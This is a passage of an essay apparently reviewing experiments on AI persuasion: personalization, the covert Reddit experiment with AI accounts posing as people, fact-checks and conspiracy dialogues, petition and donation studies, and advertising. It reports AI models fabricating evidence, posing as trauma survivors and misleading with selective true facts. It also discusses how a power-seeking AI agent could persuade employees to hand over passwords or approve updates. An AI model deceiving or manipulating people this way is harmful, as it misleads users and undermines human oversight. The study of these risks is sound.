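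Hackenburg and colleagues give a much more precise estimate from their experiments on British adults. They told some models how the person had rated the issue and the reason they gave. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as age and party, and used the same data to pick the most promising of several draft replies. Across these methods, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalization.

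The difference may arise because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates. A persuader with so little space has to choose its arguments carefully, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the personal data to choose them, since its style hardly changed. A model that makes 20 claims will probably include one that suits the reader even without personal data. To test this, researchers could randomly vary both the length of the messages and the model's access to personal data.

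The estimate of 0.43 points also leaves out the benefit of adapting during a conversation, because a chatbot without personal data can still adapt to what people type. A man who objects to higher taxes will probably say so within a turn or two, so the estimate measures the benefit of knowing about him in advance. Nobody has cleanly measured the benefit of adapting as he talks. GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than with a single message, but a conversation also takes longer and contains more arguments.

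Other evidence on live adaptation is mixed. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a chatbot that asked people for their own reasons to reconsider and offered no arguments was often the least persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their donations. But *Can Personalization Persuade?* describes small field studies in which messages worked better when they drew on a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which kinds of appeal work on a particular person. A system can build this profile from the person's earlier reactions.

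### The covert experiment on Reddit

The participants in these AI experiments had signed up for a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part. They used the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI accounts posing as people posted more than 1,500 comments. Some comments used generic arguments. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which AI models had guessed from the person's earlier posts. A third group of comments came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

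The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer condemned the researchers, and their draft paper was taken offline. Reddit did let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?*, using an AI model to label them.

They found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, and some accounts posed as professionals or trauma survivors. About 75% appealed to outside sources, and 93% openly disagreed with the poster in some way. Earlier studies found that most human arguments on the forum contain no appeal to authority. The comments are good evidence of what AI models will write when researchers tell them to persuade people and disregard ethics.

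The archived comments are poor evidence of how well using personal data worked. Some accounts reportedly won between 6 and 12 deltas, but the archive doesn't record which comments used personal data, so nobody can compare those with the generic ones. Jaidka and Ahmed also had no human comments from the same threads to compare with the archived ones. Even a clear success would be hard to interpret, because an invented story about being a trauma counsellor might win a delta without any tailoring. Forum members pointed out that some of the accounts that replied might have been bots.

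### Why studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare personalized messages with. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailored messages did 1.7 points better than messages tailored to the wrong traits but 1.4 points worse than generic ones. Without the generic messages, tailoring would have looked promising. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worst in both, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones only in the second. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring is therefore the harm done by mismatched messages, which a persuader can also avoid by sending generic ones.

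The kind of data may also matter. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, notes that studies using psychological data tended to find a benefit and studies using demographic data did not, but that the studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that psychological data works better. For example, some of the studies with positive results measured ratings or sales, while most of those with disappointing results measured opinions.

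A third explanation is that the persuaders chose their messages differently. Tappin and colleagues chose theirs using data on how people had reacted, while GPT-4 had to guess from someone's age or party what would appeal to them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that personal data adds to a persuader's options without removing any. A perfect persuader could still use the generic message, so the data could never make it less persuasive. When tailored messages persuade less than generic ones, the model is using the data badly, which a better model might not do.

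### How much better data could add

Even a perfect user of personal data faces a limit, because targeting helps only if different messages work on different people. Suppose one message moves drivers by 10 points and students by 8, another does the reverse, and the two groups are equally large. Either message sent to everyone moves opinion by 9 points on average. Sending each group its better message moves opinion by 10, so perfect targeting adds only 1 point. If each message instead moved one group by 16 points and the other by 2, either message alone would still average 9, but perfect targeting would reach 16. For any set of messages,

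maximum gain = average effect if everyone gets their own best message − average effect of the best single message

The experiments measure how much a persuader actually gained, which may be far below this maximum. Suppose a persuader has ten messages that work equally well on average, and each person's reactions vary around that average in a bell curve. Perfect knowledge of those reactions would then add about 1.54 times their standard deviation. If the persuader can only guess, the gain shrinks in proportion to r, the correlation between its guesses and the real reactions. Three very different situations would produce a gain close to the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found:

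| SD of people's reactions, in points | r | Gain from guessing | Gain from perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 4.6 |

Better data could increase the original effect of 8.5 points by half if people's reactions differ a lot and the models were guessing badly, but it is useless if reactions hardly differ. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people react similarly, and earlier research also found that political messages have similar effects on different demographic groups. That is a good reason to expect little benefit from knowing someone's age or party. But two people of the same age and party could still react differently for reasons that surveys don't measure, and Argyle and colleagues accept that facts that are hard to obtain might help more.

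Researchers could have the same people discuss many issues and check whether an approach that persuades someone on one issue keeps persuading them on others. If it doesn't, a profile of which approaches work on that person would be useless, however much data went into it.

None of these experiments gave a persuader a detailed personal history, such as years of someone's e-mails or the months of conversation that an AI assistant might remember. A persuader with that history might know that a woman opposes a council's plans because the council once mishandled her mother's care, a reason she would never mention in a survey. Personal data could also help much more with deception than with honest argument. For instance, a scammer could use it to send an employee a fake request that sounds like their manager and mentions the right project.

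## How people respond to factual corrections

If people kept their false beliefs regardless of evidence, even a very skilled persuader might have little power over them, though anyone it did deceive would be hard to correct. If people do respond to evidence, optimists can still hope that they move mainly towards the truth. A dishonest persuader would then have a disadvantage that skill could not fully overcome.

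### The backfire effect

For years the best-known finding about corrections was that they can strengthen the false beliefs they are meant to correct. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) called this the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail*.

In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives, 32% of those who didn't see this correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who did. Among everyone else, the correction lowered the figure from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads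 against unwelcome information, and may think of so many counterarguments that they end up more sure of their original belief.

The second round, with 197 students, produced mixed results. When an article corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, conservatives' agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67%. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research had no clear effect on liberals, the group most likely to believe it. In a simplified version of the Iraq experiment, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that there had been no weapons of mass destruction, reversing the original result.

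The evidence for backfire was always weak. The first experiment included only 33 conservatives, and the effect would have disappeared if a few of them had answered differently. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire, even though Wood and Porter chose polarised issues where they expected it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) also found no backfire in three large experiments.

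Poor measurement may explain some of the early results. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce backfire on vaccine myths. It notes that single-question measures are often unreliable and that researchers have linked them to apparent backfire. Random errors can easily look like a real effect in a sample of 33 people, though they matter little in a sample of thousands.

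In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), Nyhan revises his earlier view and calls backfire extremely rare in practice. He says that journalists and other researchers read far more into the 2010 paper than it found. Backfire therefore gives optimists no reason to think that people's minds can't be changed.

### What corrections change, and for how long

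Corrections usually have a modest effect. In experiments that Porter and Wood ran in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020, fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Nyhan reports that corrections have smaller effects on real political questions than on other subjects, and that published estimates may be too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

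Many of the gains from corrections also fade. Nyhan's example is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. After Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 that share had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan thinks people drift back partly because politicians and media on their own side keep repeating the false claim, while few people see the correction more than once and many never see it. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

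Correcting people's beliefs may not change their loyalties. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign, including his suggestion that violent crime was soaring. Some participants also read a rebuttal by Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman. Reason reports that even in this group, Trump supporters' average rating of the level of crime was 3.62 with the fact-check and 4.17 without it. Among Clinton supporters, it was 2.9 with the fact-check and 3.3 without it. But the fact-checks had no measurable effect on how favourably people viewed Trump. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) similarly report that corrections about COVID-19 vaccines made people's beliefs more accurate but didn't make them more willing to be vaccinated.

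Loyalty that survives a factual correction both hinders and helps a persuader. An agent that changed what people believe about crime wouldn't necessarily change whom they vote for. But if people can accept that a politician misled them and still like him just as much, they might also stay loyal to an AI after someone exposes its lies.

### AI dialogues with conspiracy believers

Ordinary fact-checks give everyone the same argument. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in the journal Science that tested whether an AI could do better by responding to each person's own reasons. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

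Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was no smaller two months later. Belief fell even among people who said the theory was important to their identity. Most participants still leaned towards believing their theory afterwards. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

The model seems to have persuaded people mostly with evidence. In a later experiment, the same researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts, and the effect disappeared. People who believe conspiracy theories may seem immune to evidence partly because few of the people they talk to know enough to answer the particular points that convinced them.

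The lack of fading is surprising, since more than half of the effect of AI conversations about political issues disappears within a month. Perhaps believers can't easily go back to relying on a favourite piece of evidence once they learn it is wrong, whereas an opinion on tax policy depends on many considerations that keep changing. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of experiment differ in other ways.

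AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about these events. Those who talked to an AI about their theory came to believe it less than control participants, who either chatted about something else or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, they also believed other conspiracy theories less in some analyses, but not in others.

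### AI that argues for conspiracies

These results are encouraging only if AI is worse at spreading false beliefs than at removing them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

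The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale, and how many of the AI's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Rise when AI argued for | Fall when AI argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
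| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When the models were free to lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. The study had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies of this kind found that people who chat with an AI about something unrelated hardly change their beliefs.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success in promoting conspiracies by about two thirds but made little difference to its success in opposing them. One reason is that in 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. In the other conversations, the model was still 64% as effective as the standard version. It misled people mostly with true statements, by leaving out context or combining facts to imply something false,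 so a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find little to correct.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy it was supposed to promote, even though the researchers gave it permission to invent evidence, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that is hard to use for this kind of deception. That helps against people who misuse AI, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that had its own reasons to deceive.

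### Whether truth has an advantage

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also found little sign that people favour true claims. Listeners hardly noticed false claims and felt they had learned as much from them as from accurate ones. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims did. The researchers didn't randomly vary accuracy, so these correlations can't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one in the same conversation.

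A ban on lying made the case for conspiracies much weaker, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive about British politics. This is probably because most policy debates have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader gains little by lying. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence in its favour, and a persuader who can't invent any soon runs short. On this view, truth has an advantage because more honest evidence supports it, and that advantage disappears when the persuader can make up evidence that listeners can't check.

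Costello and colleagues found some signs that the AI was still more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy. In their first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it did so, compared with 7% when it argued for a conspiracy. Part of this gap may come from the scale. People started at about 55 out of 100 on average, so a typical person could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

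A clearer difference appeared when participants wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, and the other two models did no better. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits Mercier's view that people check claims more carefully when a mistake would harm them. This caution would slow the spread of a false belief, but it wouldn't protect someone whom an agent asks to do a favour in private.

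Corrections also worked well against the AI's lies. In the first experiment, the researchers told misled participants about the deception, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that people don't get stuck with beliefs a dishonest AI has given them. But the correction came immediately, from the people who had arranged the deception, and the dishonest AI had no chance to reply. A real victim might not hear a correction for months, if ever, and a persuader still in contact with them could explain it away. Because the researchers were ethically obliged to correct the lies at once, they couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

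People who think persuasion has a ceiling can't rely on evidence failing to change people's minds, or on false evidence being much less convincing than true evidence. They can still argue that lies are easily undone when someone can answer them. How much this protects people depends on whether they can check a claim before acting on it. An employee who gets a strange request can ring the manager who supposedly sent it. Someone who asks an AI about a subject they know nothing about often has no such check, and may not realise they need one.

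## From changed opinions to changed behaviour

An agent that wants power needs people to do things, and people often don't act on what they believe. Someone can agree that giving blood is important but never do it, because they are busy, they are scared of needles, or nobody has asked them. This gap between belief and action could limit an agent's power even if it could change anyone's mind.

### What people say and what they do

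The classic evidence for the gap comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who toured the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was widespread. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

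LaPiere's 1934 study has serious flaws. Almost half the businesses never replied, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The letter also asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met two particular guests travelling with an American professor. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that the study is also commonly misread. LaPiere was warning that answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what people will do in a specific situation, not claiming that people's real attitudes have little to do with their behaviour.

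LaPiere's hosts behaved better than they said they would, perhaps because it is harder to refuse polite guests in person than by letter. A persuader could take advantage of the same difficulty. An employee who says they would never give a stranger their password might still give it to a friendly stranger who seems to be in a hurry.

Later research found a moderate link between attitudes and behaviour. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews studies that measured people's attitudes first and their behaviour later. Across 426 studies, the average correlation was 0.30, so attitudes accounted for about 9% of the variation in what people did. Intentions predicted behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.42.

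A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that changing someone's mind will change what they do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had clearly strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The table compares this with other results that Conner and Norman report.

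| Experiments | Change in attitude or intention, in SDs | Change in behaviour, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 87 treatments that changed attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 47 that changed intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 11 that changed intentions to exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 15 that did not clearly change intentions | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In the first three rows, the change in behaviour was between a fifth and two thirds smaller than the change in attitude or intention. The true difference is probably a little smaller, because chance tends to exaggerate the change in intentions in experiments where that change is clear. In the last row, behaviour changed more than intentions did. Chance may explain part of this too, but a treatment can also change behaviour by means other than changing intentions, such as making people more confident that they can do something they already wanted to do.

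An effect of 0.36 SDs could be very useful to an agent with a large audience. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve. If half of them would do it anyway, an increase of 0.36 SDs raises the share to 64%. If only 1% would do it anyway, the share rises to 2.5%, which is about 15,000 extra people in an audience of a million. The effect would probably be smaller for a demanding action, though, since Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when a goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals.

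In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. Since more than half of an AI conversation's effect on political opinions usually disappears within a month, a persuader who wants someone to act should ask straight away. New attitudes also had more effect on things people do rarely, such as going for cancer screening, than on frequent behaviour such as diet. Persuasion is therefore more useful to an agent that needs a single favour than to one that needs someone to change how they live.

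### The petition experiments

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. About four fifths of the participants talked to an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

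Afterwards, people could sign the petition by entering their name and e-mail address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the persuasive AI. The researchers also measured three other actions:

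- People could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation. The AI increased the average donation by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus.
- They could raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and even this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.
- They could switch the money to a different charity at the end. The share who stayed with the original organisation was 11.3 points higher.

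The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight sets of instructions, which raised signing by 19.7 points on average. The most effective instructions, which let the model choose freely among all the other strategies, added 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit promise added 20.6.

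Telling the model to supply facts about the issue added the least, at 16.2 points, though it was among the best ways to change opinions. Similarly, in the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 SDs, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures. The methods that people said taught them the most also changed opinions the most, but they didn't produce more signatures.

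More generally, the researchers found no clear relationship between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few methods to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The figures also compare methods rather than people, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. The results for factual instructions are more convincing because the researchers had planned that comparison before the second experiment.

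These findings make it risky to draw conclusions about power over people from experiments that measure only opinions. AI beats expert humans at changing opinions apparently because it can supply more facts, but facts seem relatively ineffective at getting signatures.

### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

The AI changed people's behaviour more than their opinions. All eight strategies clearly increased signing of the petition, but some had no clear effect on support for it. In the second experiment, the AI moved support by an average of 0.15 SDs. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so a rise of 19.7 points in signing is at least 0.39 SDs, more than twice the change in support.

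The researchers explain this with political scientists' distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among participants who didn't already support their petition, while the effect on behaviour was concentrated among those who did. The AI seems to have reduced opposition without getting many opponents to act, and to have got supporters to do something they already approved of. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters have less room to move up the opinion scale, and report that this doesn't explain it.

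Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people already support a petition. If a conversation gets an extra 40% of them to sign, and an extra 5% of the other 600, it adds 190 signatures, 160 of them from existing supporters. A more convincing argument could persuade many of the 600 and still hardly change the total, if the converts don't care enough to sign.

This fits Mercier's view that propagandists mostly rouse people who already agree with them. An agent's power may therefore depend less on converting people than on how many sympathisers it can reach and how much they are willing to do.

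We can't tell how much the AI's skill contributed. People in the control group had just been chatting about a different topic, such as fluoride or recycling, when they got the chance to sign. Talking about the cause for seven minutes with almost any competent speaker might have produced many of the same signatures. The fairly small differences between strategies are some evidence for this, and the researchers suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

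### AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports three studies of opinions and a fourth that tested how well AI and human experts could get people to give to charity. The fourth study had 2,888 participants. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. A control group had a chat that wasn't about politics. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

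People gave 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

The £1 limit may have hidden some of the canvassers' skill. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 from each, so its canvassers are probably used to looking for the minority who will give a lot, whereas this experiment rewarded getting a little from everyone. People may also give away an unexpected bonus more easily than money they already had. The researchers had included an AI slowed to human typing speed in an earlier study but didn't in this one, so we don't know whether the AI's appeals were better or just longer.

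About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and offered them the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision, so there was no evidence that one conversation had made people habitual donors. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p (95% confidence interval −2.2p to 5.0p).

The loss of influence matters less when the persuader needs only one action. The charity keeps the first donation even if the donor gives nothing the second time, and an agent that has obtained an employee's password can still use it after the employee has changed their mind. Some actions also give the persuader more opportunities to contact the person. Everyone who signed a petition agreed to receive e-mails from the organisation behind it, which could then ask for something else.

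### How costly an action AI can get

Other experiments help show the possible limits of AI's influence over behaviour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let people choose a book to receive. When a chatbot tried to steer people to the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked these books near the top. Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, but it didn't measurably increase the share who would give up a dollar to keep it.

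Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) faced a larger nominal stake, deciding how to split a £97 lottery prize with a charity if they won it. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed behaviour. But the study tested advice, and an AI told to raise as much as possible for the charity might have raised more.

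The table ranks actions roughly by their cost to the person who takes them.

| Action | Cost to the person | Effect of talking to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one free book over another | Almost nothing | 61% chose a sponsored book, against 22% with a search page |
| Signing a petition | A little time and an e-mail address | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed |
| Doing a dull task for charity | Up to 100 clicks | 2.3 more clicks |
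| Donating from a small bonus | Up to £1 or £4 | 21.3 and 4.9 points more of the bonus |
| Keeping a recommended book | $1 | No clear effect |
| Sharing a lottery prize | Up to £97, if they win | No clear effect from advice |
| Volunteering every week or making large regular donations | A lot of time or money | Not tested |
| Handing over savings or committing a crime | Possibly ruin | Not tested |

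AI has clearly succeeded only with requests for up to about £1 or a few minutes of effort. The experiments used different models, requests and comparison groups, so we can't use the table to work out how quickly AI's influence falls as requests get larger. A better experiment would randomly vary the size of the request, from a signature to a day's work, and keep everything else the same. If more capable models persuaded more people to sign but no more people to do a day's work, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on AI's power to get people to act.

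None of these actions is clearly against a person's own interests, so they hardly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closer. In a trial with 233 participants, AI agents with hidden incentives shifted preferences towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions, compared with a neutral agent. But the result is about preferences, not actions, and the researchers took steps to protect participants from harm. The trial also didn't compare AI with a trained human manipulator.

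*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* added real stakes. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health, then did one task that asked for a commitment in principle and one that involved money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour compared with a set of one-sided information cards. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. The researchers kept any potential harm small for ethical reasons, and the same reasons will probably prevent a controlled test of the table's bottom row.

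How much an action demands of a person can also be very different from how much it helps the persuader. Approving a routine-looking software update takes an administrator a few seconds, about as long as signing a petition, but it could be worth more to an AI than a million signatures. A limit on persuading people to take demanding actions would therefore limit an agent's leverage only if the agent couldn't get what it needs from easy ones.

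## Advertising, election campaigns and the cost of reaching people

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to listen. Advertisers and political campaigns have to reach people who never asked to hear from them, and they spend heavily to do it. American advertising revenue in the early 2010s was $173 billion a year, or about $500 per person, according to a World Bank blog post. Yet careful studies usually find that advertising has only a slight effect on what people buy or how they vote. If so much money and talent has so little influence, people may just be hard to persuade, and a more intelligent persuader might do no better.

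### Why advertisers rarely know what they got

The effects of advertising are very hard to measure. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval on the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company that estimated a 20% return might therefore be unable to rule out a 30% loss or a 70% gain.

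The intervals are so wide because spending varies so much from person to person. Most customers buy nothing from a given shop in a given week, and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average with a standard deviation of $100, an advertisement costs 20 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of each extra dollar as profit. To earn a 25% return, the advertisement has to raise sales by 50 cents per person. If the shop shows it to a million people and withholds it from another million, and sales rise by exactly 50 cents per person, the 95% confidence interval on the return runs from −44% to 94%.

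The online marketplace eBay tested its search advertisements by turning them off. In 2012 it stopped paying for links above the results when people searched for "eBay" on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, the economists who reported the experiments in 2015, found that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links underneath. eBay then stopped its other Google search advertising in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and sales hardly changed. The economists estimated a return of −63%, whereas a simple comparison of spending and sales would have suggested over 4,000%. The advertisements did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have found the site anyway.

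Television advertising does a little better. In a 2021 paper, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated its effect on sales of 288 consumer brands, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they belonged to different television markets. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1%. More than 80% of brands were losing money on their last dollar of advertising, and only a third profited from their advertising overall. AdExchanger's *How often does advertising really pay off* points out that at least 11.2% of the brands had a clearly positive long-term return, and that advertising may also let a brand charge higher prices, which the research did not focus on.

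### What small commercial effects can't tell us

An advertisement can be profitable even if it persuades almost none of its viewers, as long as reaching them is cheap enough. If it costs half a cent per view and persuades one viewer in 2,000 to buy something that earns the company $20, it earns back twice what it cost. An experiment would probably miss an effect that small.

The television estimates also mostly measure the effect of a well-known brand advertising somewhat more or less. Someone who has seen hundreds of advertisements for a soft drink has little to learn from the next one. The first few may have had a much larger effect, but we can't estimate its size from these studies.

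Rival advertising may also cancel out. If two soft-drink companies each win a thousand customers from the other, both campaigns worked but neither company's sales changed. This helps explain how an industry can spend billions on advertising with little change in sales. But it doesn't fully explain the small effects in these studies, because a company that stops advertising while its rivals continue should lose the customers its advertising was winning.

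The commercial evidence therefore shows more clearly that companies overspend on advertising than how far people can be persuaded. It is still evidence against the idea that professional persuaders have found a reliable way to make strangers want things. They have had a century and a strong incentive to find one, and most of them can't raise a famous brand's sales by more than a few per cent.

### Minimal effects in elections

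Federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent more than $5 billion on television and radio advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and another $1.3 billion on Meta and Google, according to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026). That comes to about $40 per vote cast in the presidential election.

Researchers have doubted the power of campaigns since the 1940s. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, before the 1940 presidential election and found that only 8% switched from one candidate to the other. For about half, the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. The study had no control group, so it could not measure the campaign's effect.

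In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters, mostly by post, by phone or on the doorstep. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people chose in a general election was zero. They had little evidence on television or online advertising. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on such advertising, run with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Watching an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect was similarly small for every kind of advertisement and viewer they compared.

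Lack of attention can't easily explain these last results, because the researchers had recruited people to watch. Simon's argument that attention is the bottleneck is therefore incomplete for presidential elections. American voters usually know the candidates and identify with a party, so a 30-second video adds little even when they watch all of it.

Before the 2020 election, academics working with Meta removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen people for six weeks. About 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users took part. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew, what they thought of the candidates or whether they voted. But parties had aimed most of the presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money, so the study was a weak test of whether advertisements can convert people.

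### When campaigns do move people

Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and in referendums on particular policies, where voters can't simply follow their party. Contact months before an election also changed people's survey answers, but the change faded before they voted. The effects of television advertising can fade too. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists randomise where its early advertisements ran. His support rose sharply in places with heavy advertising, then fell back within about a week.

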